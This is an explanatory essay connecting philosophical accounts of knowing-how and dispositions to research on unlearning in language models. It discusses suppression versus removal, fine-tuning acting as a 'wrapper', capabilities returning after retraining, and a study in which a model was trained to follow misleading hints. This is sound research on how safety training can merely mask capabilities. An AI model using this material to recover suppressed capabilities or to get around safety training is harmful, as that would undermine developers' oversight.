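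This makes practical modes much less mysterious. But it leaves the smallest operations as plain abilities, which the person has without representing them in simpler terms, so Ryle's opponents haven't turned everything into knowledge of facts.

### Ability without knowledge, and knowledge by luck

Early intellectualists also argued that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. A pianist who loses her arms in an accident can no longer play, but she still seems to know how to play as well as she ever did. Stanley and Williamson add the example of a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt she can't do herself. If knowing how were an ability, as many readers take Ryle to have held, these cases would be impossible.

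Their opponents distinguish a general ability from what circumstances allow. *Troubles with intellectualism* gives the example of a swimmer who has no water to swim in but still has the ability to swim. The pianist likewise keeps her general ability but lacks the means to exercise it. The opponents also argue that the ski instructor knows how people do the stunt, which is different from knowing how to do it herself. These replies have persuaded several recent intellectualists that knowing how brings some kind of ability with it.

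Ability without knowing how is easier to find. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she unknowingly taps on the cigarette packet, and the tapping annoys him. She succeeds every time she tries, yet both camps agree that she doesn't know how to annoy him. This fits the intellectualist view well, because Susie seems to lack knowledge of a fact. If a friend told her about the tapping, she would know how to annoy Joe.

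A second argument for intellectualism is based on intentional action rather than grammar. Someone who defuses a bomb by happening to cut the right wire hasn't defused it intentionally, apparently because he didn't know which wire would work. So doing something intentionally seems to require knowing the means. Almost everyone in the debate also accepts that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. Intellectualists say that intentional action has both requirements because knowing how to do something is, at least in part, knowing the means of doing it.

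Luck raises a different difficulty. Since Edmund Gettier's work in 1963, most philosophers have held that a true, well-supported belief isn't knowledge if it is true by luck. Yuri Cath asks whether luck also rules out knowing how. In his example, Charlie wants to change a light bulb and looks up the instructions in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. A disgruntled author has filled the book with misleading instructions, but the page on light bulbs happens to be accurate. Charlie's belief about how to change a bulb is true by luck, so it shouldn't count as knowledge of a fact. Cath thinks Charlie still knows how to change the bulb.

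Stanley replies by comparing other sentences in the family. A teacher gives each child in a class a slip of paper with the name of a city, and only one slip says "Vienna". It seems natural to say that the child with that slip knows what the capital of Austria is, though the child was merely lucky. If "knows what" can be true of someone who was lucky, it is no surprise that "knows how" can be too. This reply preserves the parallel between the two constructions, but it has the drawback of suggesting that neither always reports knowledge in the strict sense. People also disagree about the light bulb case, and a 2019 experiment on people's intuitions by Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd gave mixed results.

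For language models, not much turns on Charlie, because the minimal definition of knowledge that most experiments use counts lucky true beliefs anyway.

### Patients who learn without remembering

The objection most relevant to unlearning comes from brain damage, the closest human equivalent to deleting part of a network. In the 1950s, surgeons removed the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM to relieve his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form no new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is awkward at first for anybody. He got better over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before.

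Many psychologists concluded that the brain has a declarative system for facts and a separate procedural system for skills. If knowing how belongs entirely to the procedural system and knowledge of facts entirely to the declarative one, then intellectualism is false.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reply that HM never acquired a skill, because the experimenter told him again what to do each time he did the task. Shumita Roy and Norman Park later gave other amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess by looking at them. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only because someone explained the tool and its use to them every day. Stanley and Krakauer point out that someone who needed constant reminders of what a racket is could not play a tennis match well.

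These patients improved in what Stanley and Krakauer call motor acuity, meaning that their movements became smoother and varied less. Stanley and Krakauer compare this to perceptual learning. People get better at detecting faint motion on a screen even when they train on motion too faint to notice, and nobody would call that learning a fact. Stanley and Krakauer don't count acuity as knowledge. In their view, a skilled person uses knowledge of facts to choose the right action and acuity to carry it out precisely. Healthy people using the same tools would eventually outperform the patients, because they would notice that a certain posture helped and remember it the next day.

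Stanley and Williamson also deny that people must be able to put their factual knowledge into words. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights left-handers but can still swing his fists and say "this is how". Much ordinary factual knowledge is just as hard to express without pointing at something.

The evidence from amnesia is therefore weaker than it first seemed, because it includes no complete skill that survived without knowledge of facts. But Stanley and Krakauer explicitly concede that skill involves more than knowledge, and HM could still improve one component of skill after losing the ability to retain the other. Cath suggests that intellectualists could limit this concession by treating the procedural component as something that knowing how requires but doesn't include. Either way, removing someone's knowledge of the facts may leave behind part of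 what made their performance good.

### Skill as a disposition to know

In *Skill* (2017), Stanley and Williamson propose that a skill is a disposition to know, specifically to form the knowledge needed to guide an action at the time of acting. They no longer look for a single stored fact behind each skill. For example, a skilled tennis player facing a serve is disposed to know where it will land and where to put her racket.

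They designed the account to meet an objection they associate with Hubert Dreyfus. Experts handle situations they have never met, and no store of general rules seems to cover them all. A good conversationalist knows at one moment that she should speak and at another that she should stop. The same skill produces both pieces of knowledge, and she had neither before the conversation. Research on sport fits this picture. A cricket ball can reach 160 kilometres an hour, and advanced batsmen work out part of its path from the bowler's arm before he releases it. Psychologists have found that novice, skilled and elite players differ in how well they pick up this kind of information.

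The account also separates skill from strength. *Skill* counts two runners as equally skilled if they are equally good at judging when to save their effort and when to sprint, even if one runs a mile in five minutes and the other in six. It also answers Ryle's remark that people learn a truth all at once but acquire a skill gradually. Dispositions come in degrees, so a player can improve by becoming disposed to know the relevant facts sooner, or to know more of them.

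Stanley and Williamson agree with Ryle that skills are dispositions and that they show in indefinitely many ways. Unlike Ryle, they think a skill is in the first instance a disposition to know something, and that skilled action follows because this knowledge guides it.

Riley (2017) objects in *What skill is not* that a person may remain skilled while being firmly disposed against using her skill and against forming the knowledge that goes with it. A reformed pickpocket who takes care never to notice which pockets are open might be an example. Stanley and Williamson could say that he would still notice if he chose to look, but then the disposition they have in mind is a capacity rather than a tendency. Some dispositions to know also aren't skills. Pavese imagines someone who isn't good at mathematics but is disposed to know the answers to mathematical problems, because he trusts a reliable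 app on his phone and always gets them right.

### Skills as information in a language model

A similar disagreement has come up in machine learning. In 2024, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, who had just tested with Aghyad Deeb whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, added a side note about skills. He had framed the problem in terms of facts because facts are easiest to test, but he thought the same approach could remove the information that most skills depend on. For example, writing Python code requires knowing Python's syntax, and writing recursive functions requires knowing certain patterns. He thought developers could remove this knowledge in the same way as things that are more obviously facts.

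Roger's claim that a skill needs certain information is weaker than intellectualism, Stanley and Williamson's 2001 claim that knowing how consists in knowing facts. It is also easier to defend. GPT-3's failure to apply the order of operations shows that a model may have information but lack the skill, which Roger's claim allows. Refuting him would require a model that had lost the information but kept the skill.

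Such a model could exist if it could work the information out again. Roger saw this, and limited his example to models that couldn't rediscover recursion from scratch, especially without room to write out their reasoning. He also thought that unlearning couldn't robustly remove some abilities, and that the number of such abilities would grow as models became more powerful. Leading models now routinely reason at length before they answer, so one that lost the pattern for recursive functions might keep the skill by working the pattern out again, much as a good mathematician can derive a forgotten formula.

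A reader replied to Roger that facts and skills may not be alike inside the network, citing interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a network compute. Interpretability researchers suspected that networks memorise arbitrary facts with different circuits (sets of connected units that carry out a computation together) from the ones they use for skills. A fact is arbitrary if no rule of thumb helps to guess it, as with a stranger's birthday. In a few cases researchers had found the circuit for a skill and edited it directly. They had not managed this with large collections of arbitrary facts, and there were some theoretical reasons to think that these might always be hard to interpret. If so, skills might be easier to edit directly.

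The reply gives a reason to expect a difference in unlearning, but no measurement of one. Its distinction also differs slightly from the philosophers', because some facts follow a pattern. Most English plurals end in "s", for instance, and a network could store that as a rule instead of memorising each noun. Some skills, such as spelling English words, require memorising a lot of arbitrary detail. Whether material is patterned or arbitrary may be a better predictor of how a network stores it than whether it is a skill or a fact.

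Storage in different circuits would not refute intellectualism either. Hannah and Peter know the same proposition about riding a bicycle in different ways, and Stanley and Williamson's 2001 analysis does not require their brains to store it in the same place.

### What a developer would have to remove

Neither Stanley nor Williamson applied these ideas to unlearning, so what follows is inference. If the 2001 analysis holds for language models, then removing a model's knowledge of how to write recursive functions means removing its knowledge of a fact, namely that such-and-such is a way for it to write them. However, the model must lose this fact in its practical form. Unlearning would have succeeded if the model could no longer write the functions, even if it still passed a quiz about recursion. That model would be like Peter. If it instead failed every quiz question but went on writing working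 functions, it would be like Hannah, who can't say which way she steers, and it would still know how to write them.

Intellectualism thus gives less support than its slogan suggests to using one method to remove both facts and knowing how. It puts the two in the same category, but training that lowers the probability of certain sentences about recursion may leave the practical form of that knowledge unchanged.

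The account in *Skill* makes the task even larger. When a programmer sees that a function has to stop when the list is empty, she knows something she didn't know before reading the problem. A model's equivalent of that knowledge wouldn't be among its stored facts, and no forget set could list every instance of it. The developer would have to remove the disposition to form such knowledge, and deleting thousands of true statements about programming might not remove it. On this point, Stanley and Williamson's later view would lead to much the same advice as Ryle's.

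Intellectualism is a theory of knowing how, so it doesn't cover tendencies such as toxicity, because a readiness to insult people is not knowledge. *Skill* notes that dispositions are a much broader class than skills, including fragility and stamina. It also objects to theories that equate skill with "mere abilities or propensities to act". Both *Skill* and Stanley and Krakauer take up Aristotle's test for the difference. A skilled person can show her skill by making mistakes on purpose, as when a strong player loses deliberately and nobody notices. Character traits are different, since a person doesn't show generosity by choosing not to give, and a model doesn't show rudeness by holding back insults.

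Intellectualism could still be indirectly relevant to toxicity. If insulting someone on purpose requires knowing how to insult people, then a model without that knowledge could not do it on purpose, assuming models do anything on purpose. But removing that knowledge would also remove the model's ability to write a villain's lines, and perhaps its ability to recognise an insult when a moderator asked about one.

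Removing knowledge might not stop the behavior. If Susie annoys Joe by tapping, a habit she is unaware of, deleting everything she knows about annoying people would not stop her tapping. Similarly, a model could offend readers by repeating a phrase from its training data without any information about how people take it. The developer would then do better to teach the model that the phrase is offensive than to remove anything it knows.

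## A third view: capacity or tendency, suppressed or removed

Asking whether a target is a disposition or a fact combines two questions. The first is whether the target is a capacity, something the model can do, or a tendency, something it is likely to do. The second is whether training removed the target from the model or only suppressed it. Facts count as capacities here, as they did for Ryle.

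This view combines Ryle's distinction between capacity words and tendency words with later work on how a thing can keep a disposition without showing it. No philosopher has proposed it as an account of unlearning.

### Four combinations

GitHub suppressed a capacity in its coding assistant, Copilot, but the underlying model still has it. As Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi recount in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (2025), users found that Copilot could reproduce public code almost word for word, and the company added a filter that blocks exact matches.

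Removing a capacity takes more planning. *DETER* (2026) describes two methods, gradient routing and SGTM, in which developers let only designated weights learn from texts on a dangerous subject. Deleting those weights later should remove the capacity if none of it has leaked into the rest of the network. SGTM holds up well against attempts to train the capacity back in.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example of a suppressed tendency in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a senior researcher had given E as the answer. The model then switched to the hinted wrong answer on 70% of the questions it got right without a hint. Training on a thousand hinted questions with sound reasoning and correct answers cut this to 6%. However, they found that this kind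 of suppression is often shallow, and that further training easily brings the behaviour back.

Clear cases of a removed tendency are harder to find. PEARL, He and colleagues' own method, starts the model partway through a cheating answer and rewards it for recovering. This cut the share of hints the model followed to 2%, and in most of their experiments cheating returned less than after other methods. But the model had followed 26% of such hints before it was trained to cheat. Undoing that training alone would have brought the rate back to about 26%, so PEARL must have added some resistance to hints. That resistance, if strong, could also explain why cheating returned less.

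Ryle's dog could not tend to howl if it were unable to howl. Likewise, removing a capacity from a model ends any tendency that needs it, so a low rate of bad behaviour is ambiguous. When He and colleagues used gradient ascent on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, cheating fell from 72% to under 1% because the model had stopped giving sensible answers to the hinted questions. It answered under 1% of them correctly.

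### How to measure a tendency

The more of a capacity a model has, the better it should do. Item response theory, which psychologists use to score tests, expresses this as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, *a* controls how steeply success rises with ability, and σ is the same squeezing function as in the DPO loss. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

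With a tendency, a model can have too much or too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the sure $10, so only a model between the two extremes makes the best choice. They therefore assign each question a favoured band of the trait, from *b*ₗ to *b*ᵤ, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

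$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

With *r* for half the width of the band, the two adjustments in this formula are

$$A = \frac{1}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad a' = a - 1 + e^{1/r}$$

They make success certain in the middle of the band and about as likely as failure at its edges, whatever the band's width. Suppose a model that likes red must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can like red much more and still choose correctly. The band is narrower in the $101 case, but a model with the right preferences should succeed in both.

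If the band runs from −2 to 4 and *a* = 1, then *r* = 3, *a*′ is about 1.40 and *A* is about 1.03. The last column shows what happens without the upper bound.

| Level of the trait (θ) | Success with a band from −2 to 4 | Success with no upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.9997 |

Raising the trait from 1 to 6 sharply lowers performance on a question with a band and slightly improves it on a question with no upper bound. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that the second formula turns into the first as *b*ᵤ goes to infinity, so a capacity is mathematically the limiting case in which a model can't have too much of the trait. In that limit, the falling curve approaches 1 at every level of the trait, *A* approaches 1 and *a*′ approaches *a*, which leaves σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)).

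Toxicity complicates this because, for ordinary requests such as replying to a customer, its band has no lower bound. Success on these requests falls as toxicity rises, which is the opposite of how it changes with a capacity. So a tendency doesn't need a band with two ends. But the band depends on the task, and a request to write a villain's lines has a different one. Minimizing a model's toxicity may therefore improve its replies to customers but make its fiction worse.

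To test the formula, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed twelve models to show a trait at seven levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and estimated the trait from the answers. For most models and traits, the estimates closely followed the instructions. Instructions don't change the weights, so the same weights can usually produce opposite tendencies. A measured tendency is a property of a model under particular conditions, so a low measurement doesn't show that the weights have lost what produces the behaviour.

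### Masks, finks and antidotes

Many philosophers, including Ryle, once held that a thing is disposed to do something under certain conditions if it would do it under those conditions. A glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break when struck. On this analysis, suppression is the same as removal, because a model that wouldn't insult anyone has no disposition to insult people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the counterexamples. In 1994, C. B. Martin imagined a live electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live, but it wouldn't conduct if touched. Martin's device is a fink, which removes a disposition under the conditions that would otherwise make it show.

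Mark Johnston's example was a fragile glass in protective packing. The packing leaves the glass fragile but blocks the process by which a blow would break it. Johnston called this kind of blocker a mask, and Alexander Bird called it an antidote. Someone who swallows arsenic with its antidote may survive, although the arsenic is still poisonous.

David Lewis amended the analysis to require that the thing keep the internal property behind the disposition for long enough. This solves the problem of the wire, which would conduct if it kept its free electrons, but not that of the glass, which keeps its structure inside the packing and still doesn't break. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed instead that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which it is struck. This allows for masks and for one glass being more fragile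 than another. It suits tendencies well, but for a language model someone has to decide which cases count, including whether to count those in which a user has retrained the model.

Copilot's filter is a mask, and so is any program that checks a model's replies and withholds the bad ones. Anyone who copies the model's weights without the filter gets the disposition unmasked. A fink, which is rarer in practice, would be a service that replaced a model's weights with harmless ones whenever a question about viruses arrived. Masks can also block abilities. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, argues that neuroscientists who manipulated someone's decisions would mask her rational abilities, and that this explains why she wouldn't be responsible for what she did.

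### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that further training often removes nothing, even though, unlike a filter, it changes the weights themselves. They trained small networks to count letters in strings, with many examples of counting *a* and very few of counting *b*. They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b*, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. A network could get these right by counting *a*, as before, and adding one.

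The networks seem to have done something like this. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored their ability to count *a*'s and damaged the new skill. A probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the activations. Jain and colleagues called the small added part a wrapper. Fine-tuning with larger steps changed the original ability more.

Jain and colleagues also trained small language models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. After the most effective of three recipes, 12% of the stories still had a twist, according to an automatic classifier, which matched a control model that had never seen stories with twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%. The fine-tuned model evidently had a head start,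 though the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The other two recipes left twists in 31% to 69% of stories before any retraining, so they had barely suppressed the capacity.

These models were small, and the fine-tuning was gentle compared with pretraining. Jain and colleagues also count a capability as present if a simple readout from some layer gives the right answers, whatever the model outputs, so their definition already allows a model to have a capability that never appears in its output. The picture has nevertheless been applied to larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" and leaves the underlying capabilities in place.

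### Whether a thing can mask its own disposition

A wrapper is part of the model's weights, unlike a filter, which is outside the model. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside a thing can mask or fink one of its dispositions, and whether a detoxified model is still toxic depends on the answer.

Randolph Clarke thinks a person's own disposition can mask their ability. His example, which Kittle recounts in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (2015), is a childhood football game in which Clarke broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. Clarke thinks he was able to score, but that his disposition to drop the ball masked that ability.

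Sungho Choi replies that this reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust, but it forms a protective layer of oxide. If a thing can mask its own dispositions, it seems that aluminium is disposed to rust and a healthy bird is disposed to drop from the air. Choi would rather say that a thing with such an internal block doesn't have the disposition. Handfield agrees in *Unfinkable dispositions*, and thinks this is one way dispositions differ from properties such as shape.

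Lauren Ashwell objects that Choi's view makes the block look pointless. Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, develops this objection with a robot whose battery could electrocute anyone who touched it, except that an internal part disconnects the battery at the first touch. If the robot isn't disposed to electrocute people, it is hard to see why it needs the part. Tugby argues that the robot couldn't gain this disposition when someone takes the part out, because doing so adds nothing to the robot and a mere absence can't create a disposition, so the robot must have had it all along.

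Tugby concludes that a thing has a blocked disposition if part of it would ordinarily produce the behaviour and one could remove the block without adding anything. Aluminium fails this test because the only way to stop it forming its protective skin is to turn it into something else, such as an alloy. The bird passes, and he accepts that it is disposed to fall, since it has to work constantly to stay up.

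Deleting neurons comes close to Tugby's test, though he wasn't writing about neural networks. Jain and colleagues deleted a few without adding anything, and the model's old counting ability returned. Recovery through retraining is weaker evidence of suppression, because retraining adds something. However, researchers choose which neurons to delete by searching for deletions that bring the ability back, and a long enough search might create an ability that training never produced. This is unlikely when they delete only 5 to 15 neurons. The same test could apply to toxicity, since directions that promote toxic words can survive DPO.

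Kittle's solution doesn't require choosing between Clarke and Choi on every case. He argues that "disposed to break when dropped" is incomplete until someone specifies the circumstances. A metallurgist may find that a metal rod breaks when dropped near absolute zero and still truly say that it isn't disposed to break in her kitchen. He adds that some dispositions must show more often than others. A boy might count as disposed to score if he would score on 30% of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it on 20%, so he could have both dispositions at once. But a bird that would fly on nearly every occasion can't also be disposed to fall on most of them.

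On Choi's view, a detoxified model is no longer toxic, though retraining could make it so again, while Clarke's view allows that it is still toxic. Choi and Clarke could still agree about everything the model would do. Following Kittle, a developer can say that the model isn't disposed to insult people as released, but is disposed to do so after a hundred steps of further training. A company that keeps the weights private may care only about the model as released, but one that publishes them has to consider what users can train it to do.

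### Three modes of forgetting

Aslam and colleagues distinguish three modes of forgetting. They use "know" in a minimal sense, in which a system knows something if it has encoded it in a form it can reproduce or act on.

In the strongest mode, the system never knew the thing or has completely forgotten it. For version 2.0 of the image generator Stable Diffusion, Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which made such pictures harder to generate. In the middle mode, the system has forgotten something imperfectly, so the information may resurface. Aslam and colleagues give the invented example of Dorian, whom a language model falsely links to fraud. The developers adjust the weights to weaken the link while keeping other information about him, such as his skill at gardening. In the weakest mode, the system knows something but doesn't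 act on it, as with Copilot's filter. Aslam and colleagues call this suppression and don't regard it as forgetting in the strict sense.

They argue that suppression may not satisfy people even if it never fails. If a state recorded where all its citizens went, promising never to use the records wouldn't answer the complaint that it has them at all. This argument is good for private facts but weaker for tendencies. Hardly anyone has a right to a model that lacks the capacity to be rude, so reliably suppressing rudeness may be enough.

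The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also has three levels, from behavioural suppression to true forgetting, but it classifies the same methods differently. Aslam and colleagues place approximate unlearning, which adjusts a trained model's weights, in their middle mode, while the survey places most gradient-based methods at the level of suppression because the knowledge may persist in the weights. The experiments by Jain and colleagues support the survey's caution. Further training may weaken knowledge or only cover it up, and researchers have to test each case to find out which.

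Judging whether a model has truly forgotten something requires a standard of comparison. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes two. Untraining, which Yoon and colleagues call machine unlearning, is judged against a model trained without particular examples. Unlearning removes the whole behaviour that the examples represent, so it is judged against a model trained without any instance of that behaviour. If a developer untrains a few insults, the model may still insult people because of the other insults in its training data.

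Untraining the model that learned to cheat would mean returning it to following 26% of hints. Unlearning would mean making it match a model that had never read an example of anyone following a misleading hint, and nobody has such a model. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to list every instance of a behaviour. This is a particular problem for tendencies such as toxicity, which take many forms.

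### What each view leads one to expect

The distinction between suppression and removal is useful only if it lets researchers predict which targets will come back, from evidence such as probes or the deletion of neurons. It would be empty if they called a target suppressed only once it had come back. If targets came back quickly after those tests had found no trace of them, that would count against the distinction. So would a finding that facts and tendencies respond differently to the same method even when the tests show equal traces of both, because the original distinction between facts and dispositions would then still matter.

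The first two columns are inferences from what Ryle, Stanley and Williamson held.

| | Ryle | Stanley and Williamson | Capacity or tendency, suppressed or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location in the network** | No prediction. | No prediction. | No prediction about whether facts and tendencies lie in different places. After suppression, tests should still find the target. |
| **Method** | No prediction about which method works, but capacities and tendencies need different standards of success. | Deleting facts removes knowing how only if their practical form goes too. No prediction for tendencies. | The same methods can work on both. Training that only targets outputs is likely to suppress. |
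| **Return** | No prediction. | No prediction. | Suppressed targets of either kind return after little retraining. Removed ones return no faster than in a model that never had them. |
| **Filtering of training data** | No prediction. | Leaving out the facts behind a skill prevents it, unless the model can work them out. No prediction for tendencies. | Filtering prevents capacities that the model can't rebuild. It does less against tendencies that draw on capacities the model needs anyway. |
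| **Spread** | Removing a fact affects everything the fact guides. A tendency with many forms may survive the loss of one. | Removing facts weakens the skills that use them. No prediction for tendencies. | Removing a capacity ends the tendencies that need it, but not the reverse. Suppression may fail in conditions unlike those of training. |

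## Where facts and tendencies lie in the network

Atil and colleagues argue that facts and tendencies lie in different places in the network, and so should be treated as different unlearning problems. They cite experiments that traced facts to particular layers and tokens, and their own finding that toxicity is spread over many layers. But researchers use "where" in two senses, and some compare a fact located in one sense with a tendency located in the other.

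### Weights and directions

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. The attention part copies information to a token from the tokens before it. The feed-forward part, which machine-learning papers call the MLP, then processes each token on its own. It takes in an activation *x* and adds to it the sum

$$\sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Each unit *i* has a key vector *k*ᵢ and a value vector *v*ᵢ, both made of weights. The key determines which activations switch the unit on, and the value is what the unit then adds. The function *g* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero.

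Locating a fact or tendency can mean finding the weights that produce it, such as the keys and values of certain units. It can also mean finding a direction in activation space that a probe can use to detect it. Finding one doesn't guarantee finding the other. A model that screens comments must have activations that differ between insults and civil remarks, so a probe can detect insults even if the model never writes them. Similarly, a probe that reads a fact at layer 20 doesn't show which earlier weights supplied it.

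Value vectors have the same number of dimensions as activations, so researchers can check whether any unit's value vector points along a direction that a probe has found.

### Tracing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a way of finding which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. The method runs the model on the same sentence three times. The example here uses the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of" and probabilities from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), measured in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

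1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the program saves the activation for every token at every layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
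3. In the restored run, the program adds the noise again, but at one token and one layer it replaces the noisy activation with the saved clean one. The later layers then run as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" rose to 0.4, for example, that activation would have an effect of 0.399.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which activations carry the fact. Researchers often restore a few neighbouring layers at once.

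Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the feed-forward parts and only 1.6 for the attention parts. Activations at the end of the sentence in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, since the model's answer is computed from them.

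Meng et al. (2022) concluded that feed-forward units in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. To test this, they rewrote facts by changing the weights of one middle layer, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Each change had rank one, so it responded to a single direction in the layer's input. On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

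### The traced layer and the best layer to edit

Causal tracing restores activations, not weights, and a successful edit in one layer doesn't show that edits in other layers would fail. These results therefore don't show that a fact is stored at a specific location in the weights, although they seemed to.

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where a fact lies, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. If it does, edits should work best where the traced effect is strongest. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change. The researchers then used Meng and colleagues' method to insert false answers at various layers, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between traced effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other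 layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the traced effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that the edits worked almost everywhere. Their average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by making the right answer less probable. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more to explain, but the traced effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

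*Does Localization Inform Editing?* suggests that a model gathers information about a subject gradually over many layers, so a change to one layer can override what the others contribute. This matters for unlearning because overriding a fact may only suppress it. The paper's scores measure whether the model's answer changed, not whether the old fact was still in the weights. Causal tracing is a poor guide to where one can change an answer, but the experiment leaves open whether another way of locating a fact would help to remove it.

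### Aiming at the look-up stage

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about whether an athlete plays basketball, baseball or football. They distinguished two stages of recall. In the look-up stage, some feed-forward layers add the sport to the activations for the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, other components turn that information into an answer.

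To find the look-up layers, they trained probes to read the sport at each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They also used causal tracing to choose an equal number of weights. They expected tracing to favour the extraction stage, because it ranks components by their effect on the output.

Next, Guo and colleagues trained only the chosen weights to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. When they put the question in multiple-choice form, only the edits to look-up layers carried over meaningfully, and those models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the look-up layers.

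Probing gave a similar result. After edits guided by tracing, probes on the early layers still identified the athletes' true sports with almost 100% accuracy, so those edits had mostly suppressed the facts rather than removing them.

This is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found. Editing almost any layer can change an answer, but the choice of layer matters much more for weakening the information behind it. However, the evidence from retraining comes from one task. With a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered almost nothing whichever weights Guo and colleagues had edited, so the test couldn't show which choice was better.

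Nobody knows independently where a model's facts lie. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localisation method against another is circular, because both can agree and be wrong. It therefore assigns a piece of knowledge to specific weights before the model is trained on the data. Guo and colleagues avoid most of the circularity by testing with multiple-choice questions and retraining, which don't depend on how they chose the weights. Their probe results are less independent, because they also used probes to help choose the look-up layers.

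### Toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues' *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) located a tendency in both senses. They studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 feed-forward units in each. They trained a probe on the model's last-layer activations, using 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly, and they used its weights as a direction for toxicity.

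They then searched the feed-forward units for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and kept the closest 128. Comparing a value vector with the vectors for individual tokens shows which words it makes more likely. One of the 128 promotes swear words, another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Different units promote different forms of abuse, which roughly parallels Ryle's point that some dispositions show in many different ways.

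Lee and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects what the model writes, since a probe trained on other people's comments might only detect how a model recognises toxicity. They subtracted the direction from the last-layer activations while GPT-2 continued 1,199 especially provocative prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting just one of the toxic value vectors instead lowered it to 0.305.

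Next, they trained the model with DPO on pairs of civil and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. This lowered toxicity to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. The cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout the model, including for the keys and values of the toxic units. The training did change how strongly those units switched on, because tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the activations away from the units' keys.

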